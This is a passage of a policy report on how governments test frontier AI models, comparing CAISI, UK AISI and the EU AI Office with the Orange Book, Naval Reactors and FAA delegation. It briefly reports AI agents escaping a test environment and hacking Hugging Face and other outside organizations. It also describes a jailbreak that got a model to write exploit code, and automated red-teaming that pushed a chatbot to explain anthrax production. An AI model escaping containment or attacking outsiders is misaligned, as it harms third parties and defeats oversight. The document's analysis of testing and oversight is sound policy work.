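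The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. People disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking ability of the more advanced model.

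Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including an older, smaller Anthropic model and a Chinese model, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but others can check this claim by running the same models. The government also lifted its controls after Anthropic added a filter for this one technique, which is more consistent with a narrow weakness than with a complete bypass.

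The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30.

The central question in the dispute was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. CAISI was well placed to answer that, yet its tests seem to have had little influence on the ban. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly either briefed officials on the model's abilities or was briefed on them, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce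 Department to help restore access.

CAISI may have had more influence at the end, when the Trump administration lifted the export bans. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau, according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so the public knows its verdict only from Anthropic, whose model it tested.

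### Authority without the testers

OpenAI changed its plans next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release on July 8. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Critics with different politics now describe the voluntary system as compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the left. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a clear role for Congress or the courts.

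An article in Just Security, a publication on national security law, argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no basis in statute. But the courts can protect only companies willing to sue, and both Anthropic and OpenAI did what the government asked. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another fight.

The American government therefore has more authority over frontier models than the word "voluntary" suggests, but the people who test the models don't control how it is used. A CAISI tester who found a dangerous ability would have to persuade officials who apparently paid little attention to the center's work in June. Those officials can also block a model on evidence that CAISI's testers would consider weak.

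### The bills to put CAISI into law

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a statutory basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The bill had not become law when Transformer wrote about it in July.

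The bill would make it harder for a later administration to abolish CAISI, and the added job security might attract better candidates. But the center would mostly continue its present work. The bill's only step towards new powers is a study of whether CAISI needs them and whether it should leave NIST. Some members of the committee have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose duty to promote business can conflict with safety.

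A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have CAISI license private auditors. Developers would need an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that a frightening incident might create sudden interest in "beefing up" CAISI. The June ban followed such a scare, and it suggests that politicians in a hurry use whatever power they already have.

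### Britain debates compulsion

Until recently the British government saw no need to give UK AISI power over developers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Another minister gave a similar answer in the House of Lords that October.

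That approach suits a bank's chatbot, because a financial regulator can act against the bank. It doesn't help with a model that causes harm inside its developer's laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her House of Commons letter of September 4, Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

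Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider a law requiring testing before deployment if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also stressed Britain's existing access to unreleased models, which he called "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared. In late October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. By then the government had not committed to such a law.

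British access also depends on the US government. The June directive barred foreign nationals everywhere, so on its face it covered British government testers, even if Anthropic wanted them to continue. The unpublished American framework might create a more lasting obstacle. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain could require a company by law to provide a model for testing as a condition of selling it there, but it couldn't make the United States permit the transfer.

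### Europe has the powers but not the testers

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The process can run like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.
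3. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million, which gives it a strong reason to answer the Commission's letters. It is less certain that the AI Office can judge the answers. The office had just over 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them can work on frontier models because the office also promotes European AI and coordinates the rest of the act. Even UK AISI, whose technical staff concentrate on research and testing, needed an outside firm to help build Zero Energy.

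UK AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. The Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model only around June 1, PPC Land reported. The Commission didn't yet have its enforcement powers, so it had to negotiate for access as Britain does, but with a much shorter record of testing to offer in return.

The Commission first used its new powers in October, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about tests during the summer in which their models had reached the internet and attacked outside organizations. Bloomberg's sources said it may open formal investigations in December or January, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

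It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models attacked outsiders during tests inside the companies. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the act applies to models that escape a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

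Even a successful case would be weak evidence of the AI Office's technical ability. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so the Commission didn't need to discover anything, and it can build much of the case from documents. It would be harder for the AI Office to prove a model unsafe after its developer had declared it safe. The company could challenge the decision in court, and the office would need staff who could defend their methods against the engineers who built the model. The office probably has enough people to pursue a few cases based on documents, but not to run several full evaluations at once without outside help.

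### Do companies share more when they don't have to?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies cooperate more freely with a partner than with a regulator. If a report can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will review every answer, and its engineers will stop volunteering their concerns. Companies gave UK AISI access to models without safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that it reported. Britain also got access to Mythos well before the Commission did.

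Companies may have shared models with UK AISI because its tests were useful, not because it couldn't punish them. The institute had a large team years before the European Commission had any enforcement powers, so comparing the two is weak evidence that a lack of legal powers helps a tester get access. Nobody has yet compared skilled testers with and without legal powers.

Voluntary access also has limits. Companies withhold their training methods from UK AISI and decide when it sees their models. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before OpenAI published its safety documentation, which left little time for further tests if the results had raised new questions. Governments with agreements to test new models may still not learn how companies use them internally. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that companies' voluntary reports have proved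 insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use.

Opponents of the voluntary approach also worry that a tester who can lose access will avoid upsetting the company. UK AISI's critical reports on several companies' models suggest that this hasn't happened in any obvious way. But outsiders couldn't see most effects of such caution, such as the institute not requesting training records or cutting a harsh sentence from a draft. Reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models give the institute reason to worry, although OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

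The June ban is some evidence that pressure can increase cooperation. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing. It also promised to have its technical staff work beside government evaluators. Some of these commitments formalized existing practice, but the company described others as new. They would help CAISI, whose budget pays for few engineers and little computing. They would also make CAISI more dependent on a company it is supposed to judge, especially if Anthropic's staff helped decide how to run the tests.

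Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A law granting that power could also guarantee testers minimum access and time before release, and companies could still share more. The Pentagon's operational test office works under a similar rule, but it made little difference to the F-35 because it covers only full-rate production. An AI law that applied only to public release would have the same gap if companies could first deploy a model internally or give it to hundreds of partners.

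## Keeping pace with the products under test

A test result is useful only while people are still using the product tested, so a legal right to test a model before release would be worth little if the tests took longer than the model stayed in use. By Tarassenko's count, there are three generations of frontier models a year, so each is the newest for about four months. A report that comes out three months after release is useful for only a quarter of that time, but it would be useful for more than nine-tenths of the life of a product that stays current for three years.

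### The Orange Book

The American government faced this problem in the 1980s, when it began testing the security of commercial computers. The Pentagon had first paid contractors to build systems that could protect classified information. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how it decided in the late 1970s to evaluate what companies already sold instead. Lipner reviewed the government's evaluation criteria before publication and later ran a software security program at Microsoft, so he knew both the government's side and the vendors', but may sympathize with the vendors.

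In 1981 the Pentagon set up what became the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). Two years later the center published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which people called the Orange Book because of its cover. It sorted products into seven classes:

| Class | What a product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; it had failed to qualify for a higher class |
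| C1 | Users could protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security-related actions |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, and access rules that users couldn't override |
| B2 | A formal security model, a clearly structured design and checks for hidden channels |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyze and test |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a mathematical specification of the design |

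The main step was from C2, where a file's owner decided who could read it, to B1, where the computer itself stopped a program from copying secret data into a file that someone without clearance could open.

NSA staff and a few federal contract researchers did the testing through the Trusted Product Evaluation Program. By the late 1990s, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, an evaluation ran like this:

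1. The vendor, which had to be American, sent a proposal. NSA checked the vendor's finances, the likely demand and whether the product could plausibly meet the criteria.
2. Evaluators made a first technical assessment. If the product wasn't ready, the vendor got advice from NSA or a consultant.
3. A larger team reviewed the product and its documents to decide whether the evaluation could begin.
4. The vendor trained the evaluators on the product. They analyzed its hardware and software design, tested it and defended their findings before a review board.
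5. NSA's managers decided whether to put the product on a public list, with its rating.
6. When the vendor changed the product, its own security analyst examined the changes, and the review board advised on whether the rating should carry over.

### Ratings that came too late

By about 1996 the program expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take a year from the readiness review, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*. The program advised vendors to hold that review about eight months before release, so even on schedule, the rating would arrive about four months after the product went on sale.

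Earlier evaluations had often taken longer. Vendors needed about three to six years to develop and release a product, and evaluators tended to start late in that period. Their ratings often came after newer technology had replaced the product, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 study. By 1990 the center was finishing only about five evaluations a year. One staff member told the study committee, "We don't speed things up." Many of the center's evaluators had little experience with complex systems.

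The criteria could also arrive late. The database company Sybase started work on a secure product aimed at class B1 in 1985. When Sybase released it in February 1990, the center was still reviewing its rules for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to use the product for a full year before anyone published an evaluation.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that none of the computers rated by then included network software. Many owners would connect their machines to networks, so the product they used differed from the one that had been certified. For some machines, adding network software formally voided the rating.

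Disputes over the wording of the criteria added to the work. An early draft named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 evaluators gave it only a C1. They apparently objected that a new file could contain leftover data from a deleted one. Vendors also complained that evaluators demanded extensive design documents, which the Orange Book barely mentioned, for C2 and B1 products. In 1988 an evaluator wrote that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

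### Why vendors lost interest

NSA charged no fee, but vendors had to pay for documents, training, travel and engineers' time. They could recover that money only if customers cared about ratings, and most didn't. Even government agencies that were supposed to buy rated products tended to buy whatever was available and compatible with their existing computers. The study committee found that only 13 of 30 government requests for bids from 1989 required the official security standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 rating requirement for personal computers because no suitable product existed.

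The market for the higher security classes collapsed first. Digital Equipment canceled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy. The government had meanwhile lowered its aim to "C2 by '92", a slogan backed by a 1987 policy that required agencies handling sensitive information to use C2 systems. That helped, but the program issued only 76 ratings from 1984 to 1998, including repeat ratings for new versions. More than a third of them came in 1994 and 1995.

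Lipner thinks the program did more harm than good, because it diverted researchers and vendors into features that customers never used. He accepts that it made vendors take security more seriously. The controls required for C2 are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway.

### Licensed private laboratories

In 1997 NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership, which let private laboratories do most of the testing. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes how the system worked. A vendor wrote down its security claims, chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated a price. The laboratory tested the product against the claims, and government validators checked its work before issuing a certificate. NSA still tested the parts of a product that needed the most rigorous examination.

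The laboratories used the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the Orange Book and its European rival. The Orange Book program had excluded foreign vendors, so other countries built their own schemes and American companies often had to pass two evaluations. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed to accept each other's certificates up to a middle level of rigor. By 2006 the arrangement had 22 members.

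The private laboratories also tested far more products. The American list grew from about 20 products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. That is roughly 26 a year, about five times the NSA center's rate in 1990. Some of that growth came from a rule, effective July 2002, that required national security systems to use evaluated products. Officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average.

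But the government gave up some control over what the testers examined. If a laboratory found a flaw in one feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. A certificate meant only that the product met the vendor's own claims. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and laboratories also kept the partnership from collecting data on flaws, so it couldn't show whether the program made products safer.

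Many results still came too late. Of 18 agencies that bought evaluated products, 10 said the listed versions were not the latest. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could start. The government still needed its own experts, called validators, to check the laboratories. It lost about ten validators in fiscal 2005, and each replacement took 12 to 24 months to train.

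By the late 1990s, independent researchers had begun to show that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features. *Common Criteria IT Security Evaluation* (2023), a brochure from the National Information Assurance Partnership, describes laboratories checking vendors' claims against a set profile for each type of product. Such tests are easier to repeat but can miss weaknesses that the profile doesn't cover.

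### Britain's Huawei center

Britain chose a different arrangement for testing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei that British telephone operators were already using. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in the equipment. Huawei owned the center, employed its staff and paid for its work, but the staff needed the highest level of British security clearance, which the government sponsored.

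In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that Huawei employees could judge their own company independently, and wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to employ the evaluators. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, rejected that change. It argued that only Huawei employees could be sure of full access to the code, equipment and engineers, because the company had nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. Instead, GCHQ would lead the hiring of the center's senior staff, and a new oversight board, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, would check the center's work each year.

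This gave the testers unusually deep access and let them work at a reasonable pace. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* counted 38 staff and 39 completed product evaluations in 2018, about one per employee. On average, the center met its target of examining every relevant product at least once every two years. Outside auditors had no major concerns about its independence.

The center found many problems. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security in 2019. It didn't attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. Huawei had made "no material progress" on the problems raised in the previous year's report, and the board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. In 2020 the board disclosed a flaw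 of "national significance" in equipment already in use, Converge Digest reported. A later report found considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software quality over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad, and the unclear*.

The center could send Huawei a list of faults, but the underlying problem was how the company's engineers in China wrote software, and neither the center nor its board could make them change. The board's formal job was to advise the national security adviser. Operators had already installed the equipment, so they couldn't easily threaten to stop using it. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. But ministers acted mainly because new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, not because of the faults the center had reported for years.

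### Six days for Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI works much faster than any of these programs did. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to The New York Times. The testing may have taken longer than six days, because the institute may have had the model before the announcement. But it published the results while Mythos was still new, which the Orange Book program rarely managed for the products it evaluated.

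The institute had done much of the work before it received the model. Inspect, its open-source test software, separates an evaluation into a set of tasks, the model's tools and instructions, and a scorer. Engineers can run the same tasks on a new model by changing a setting, although they may need to adapt the tools to get its best performance. The institute had also built the simulated company network on which it tested Mythos. Building a test takes much longer than running it. Zero Energy took five months to build, but the institute then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

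Existing relationships with developers save time too. When Anthropic announced Mythos, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

Computers also do much of the testing. A New York Times reporter watched the institute's red team test a chatbot that refused to explain how to make anthrax. The team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. Orange Book evaluators could automate some tests, but they had to read the design documents themselves.

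### What fast tests leave out

Orange Book ratings covered both the protections a product had and how confident evaluators were that its developers had built them properly. Establishing that confidence required slow study of the design and the development process. UK AISI's quick tests measure only what a model does. Experience with the Common Criteria suggests that studying documents may not be worth the delay, although the training records that companies withhold from the institute could still help explain a model's score.

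Pressure to work quickly also steers testers toward dangers they already know how to measure. They can run a ready-made hacking test within days, but a human uplift study takes far longer. If a model has an unfamiliar ability, testers must first notice it and then build a test for it.

Developers may also change a model after the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between UK AISI's tests in April and May. A company can change a model's filters, tools or the amount of computing it can use without renaming the model. The Orange Book program had a procedure for such changes, but for C2 and B1 products it left the analysis to the vendor and only reviewed the result. Governments don't appear to have a comparable procedure for AI models.

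Automated tests make it practical to check each new version directly. At the median cost of $168 per attack, another 12 Zero Energy attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in model usage. CAISI's voluntary agreements allow testing after release, but a company can replace a filter overnight, so testers would still need the company to tell them about each important change and give them the version that customers use.

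## Own staff, contracted laboratories and licensed private testers compared

Retesting every important change to every frontier model would take many people, but a government doesn't have to employ them all. It can pay a nonprofit laboratory, rely on developers' staff for some checks, license private testers, or borrow experts for a few months. These arrangements differ in who gains the knowledge, who pays the tester, who can refuse the tester access, and what happens when the tester is wrong.

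### The Navy's reactor engineers

Among American agencies, Naval Reactors has probably gone furthest in keeping technical judgment within government. This joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy is responsible, from design to disposal, for the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Contractors run its two laboratories and make most of the equipment, but Naval Reactors writes the technical requirements, approves the detailed specifications and can reject work that falls short.

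NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors to improve its own safety practices. It counted about 380 people at headquarters, including 300 engineers, and another 240 in field offices. But a program representative said only about half of the headquarters staff were technical, according to a Department of Energy meeting transcript. The laboratories employed about 5,500 people, so Naval Reactors had one employee for every nine at the laboratories. That ratio, which excludes the shipyards and factories, is close to the one the Defense Science Board saw in the best military software programs in 1987.

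In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn calls this way of working "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" usual elsewhere in the Department of Energy. An overseer might ask whether a valve is on schedule, while a Naval Reactors engineer can tell the contractor that the valve is badly designed. Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, argues that without staff as good as the contractors' best, the organization would depend on the contractors' proposals and couldn't spot the weaknesses in them.

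It takes years to train such an engineer. Officers who wanted a headquarters job had to rank in the top tenth of their class, and candidates have three interviews before meeting the admiral in charge. Recruits take an introductory course, then spend six months at a graduate school inside one of the laboratories, where they design a reactor that must shut down safely even with a control rod stuck. They also work shifts at a real reactor and spend two weeks in a shipyard. Only engineers who have proved themselves get the authority to sign decisions.

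The director has unusual job security, whereas CAISI had three heads in four months this year. President Reagan's executive order set an eight-year term and required a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion (Reagan Library, 1982). The secretaries of energy and the Navy can end the term early only if both agree. Under the U.S. Code, the order stays in force until a law changes it, so a later president can't revoke it alone. According to the Navy, Admiral Frank Caldwell took over in August 2015 and served more than eight years.

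The safety record is excellent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the official inquiry into the space shuttle's loss, credited the program with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy now counts over 7,500 reactor-years of safe operation. It doesn't count the 1963 sinking of the submarine *Thresher* as a reactor accident, although a reactor shutdown may have kept the flooding boat from powering its way back to the surface.

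Hardly anyone has copied the arrangement, although Ronald O'Rourke, a naval analyst who works for Congress, praised it at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Case Studies in DOD Acquisition* (2014). A blog post, Acquisition Talk's *Why aren't more acquisition offices run like Naval Reactors?* (2021), points out that leaders can't give an office so much power unless it has experts at every level, which takes a long time to arrange. A reactor is also a fairly self-contained part of a ship. If an office building a communications network insisted on as much independence, it would cause trouble for everyone whose equipment had to connect to the network.

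Hyman Rickover, who founded the program and ran it for 34 years, thought nobody could master a nuclear job in a normal tour of three or four years, so he got his officers' tours extended. According to Krahn, this ruined their chances of promotion, and they either left the program or resigned from the Navy and stayed in the program as civilians. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* acknowledges that Rickover was "widely despised" in the Navy and the defense industry. GAO reviewed his ideas for reforming defense procurement at Congress's request and couldn't fully endorse all of them.

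An AI testing body could adopt the fixed term and the technical qualifications fairly easily. The power to reject work is harder to copy, because it comes partly from being the customer. Naval Reactors has only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, and many of the main ones depend on it for much of their business. OpenAI and Anthropic could survive the loss of every government contract, so a testing body would need a law to have similar power over them. It also shouldn't recruit the way Naval Reactors does. By the 1960s Naval Reactors preferred to train its own people and avoided hiring experienced outsiders, which works for reactors that stay in service for decades. AI testers who did the same would soon know little about how companies train their models.

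### Contracted laboratories

A federally funded research center can pay more than the civil service because its staff don't work for the government. In return it accepts strict conflict-of-interest rules and generally can't compete with companies for other government work, so an agency can show it a supplier's secrets.

The Aerospace Corporation has checked rockets for the Air Force since 1960. In 2003 it had about 3,200 employees, 2,200 of them technical staff. It follows a rocket from the first design requirements to launch, checks hardware and software in its own laboratories, and sends the Air Force a formal letter stating whether the vehicle is ready. The Columbia board reported that 2.9% of launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches, and gave Aerospace much of the credit. But the Air Force and commercial customers didn't always fly the same rockets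 or spend the same amount on preparation, so Aerospace's checks may explain only part of the gap.

Aerospace cost roughly $500 million to run, or about $156,000 per employee. That would be around $280,000 today, compared with the $350,000 the Institute for Progress estimates for each technical employee at CAISI. The Aerospace figure includes support staff, who cost less, so the cost per technical employee is probably similar. But a research center can pay individual specialists more than a government agency can, and keep them when politicians freeze civil service hiring.

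The center's main weakness is that it usually has one dominant customer. An agency that dislikes a finding can shrink the next contract, and the center's managers know this. The agency may also come to depend on the center, as the Pentagon's operational test office did when it lost access to its own test data for two months. The government seldom opens these contracts to competition, so it is hard to tell whether another laboratory would do the work better or more cheaply.

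A research center's advice doesn't help much if officials can ignore it. The Pentagon set up the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1984 because military software was in trouble. The institute became a leading authority on how to organize software development, but the Pentagon still lost billions of dollars on the software projects ECSS and OCX. The institute's advice may have been sound despite these losses, since program offices were free to disregard it.

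The government owns national nuclear laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore but hires contractors to run them. They are almost indispensable for testing whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets, because hardly anyone else is allowed to know the right answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has worked with Anthropic on this. In 2025 the company reported that a filter the two had built together labelled 96% of conversations correctly in early tests.

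These laboratories also show how supervision can go wrong when officials know less than the people they supervise and can check the paperwork but not the science. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress, led by the former Lockheed Martin chief Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies, found that trust between the laboratories and their government overseers had broken down. Officials were checking many individual transactions and losing sight of the laboratories' mission.

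### Letting the maker do the checking

American aviation law lets manufacturers' employees do much of the regulator's work. At Boeing, about 1,500 people examined designs and approved many of them on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing chose and paid them. The FAA office supervising them had about 45 people, or one for every 33, compared with one for every nine laboratory employees at Naval Reactors.

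The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) described a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test result.

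In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

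The official inquiries disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The House committee accused Boeing of concealment and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had unduly pressured its employees who represented the regulator. But a committee that advised the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and the certification system was basically sound.

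The critical inquiries are more convincing about the MAX, because the House committee had Boeing's internal documents and found cases in which the FAA's representatives inside Boeing kept important information from the agency. The advisers had a point about delegation in general, because American air travel became very safe under it. Using the FAA's own staff did not guarantee a good decision either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but its managers let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

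The FAA told Congress in 2019 that it would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Congress let the FAA keep delegating some of the work, but tightened the rules in a law of December 2020. The law made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who do delegated work, and limited what the agency could delegate on new critical features.

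NASA had made a similar choice in 1996, when it handed most shuttle operations to one contractor. According to the Columbia board, the contractor took over "oversight" while NASA kept "insight", which meant reviewing measurements and reports. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and less experienced ones took over supervising the contractor. A safety panel approved the new arrangement that November, and it was three years before another team warned that NASA was losing its ability to manage risk.

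The immediate cause of *Columbia*'s breakup in 2003, which killed seven astronauts, was a piece of foam that had struck the wing at launch. Outsourcing explains only part of the failure, because managers had grown used to foam strikes over 22 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a separate technical authority to decide when the program could waive a safety requirement. NASA created one, and SpaceRef published a review group's judgment that it met the board's intent.

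AI developers already test their own models, with less supervision than Boeing had. No agency selects or approves the employees who run these tests, and they don't act on a regulator's behalf.

### Licensed private testers

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the checking under government license. It would work like this:

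1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have the technical skill and can show independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
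4. The body can withdraw the developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's license.

Ball wants several bodies to compete on cost and try different methods, including heavy use of AI in the audits. He argues that a single agency tends to impose one set of rules on everyone and adapts too slowly. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed a similar market in regulation. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

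Competition could also attract developers to the most lenient body. Ball answers that when a body loses its license, all its clients lose their legal protection, so a careful company would avoid a lax body. But the commission would probably be reluctant to use this penalty. If two bodies certified all the leading developers, revoking one's license would expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

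Ball concedes that staffing the bodies would be difficult, since many of the experts would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. Staff could be required to sell those shares, recent industry employees could be kept off the boards, and the proportion of staff with industry backgrounds could be capped. The commission would have the same staffing problem. Ball suggests giving a seat on it to the head of NIST or of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, but that person would need engineers to judge the quality of audits.

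Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object to letting developers choose who tests them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), they propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The auditor would then have less reason to please the company it tests.

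A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that private testers report more accurately when the companies they test don't choose or pay them and other people check their work. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors who measured pollution at factories that had hired and paid them. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Private testers hired and paid by AI developers have much the same incentives, though a model's abilities are harder to measure a second time than smoke.

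The clearinghouse would itself be under federal control, and whoever ran it could assign the auditors. That weakens one of Garcia and Siegel Singh's reasons for favoring private auditors, which is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. Participation would also be voluntary, so the developer that most needed an audit could stay out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations. It still accepts free access and computing credits, and relies on the companies for information. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking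 out. Either way, employees at other companies may now be more careful about what they tell an outside tester.

### Borrowed experts and pooled testing

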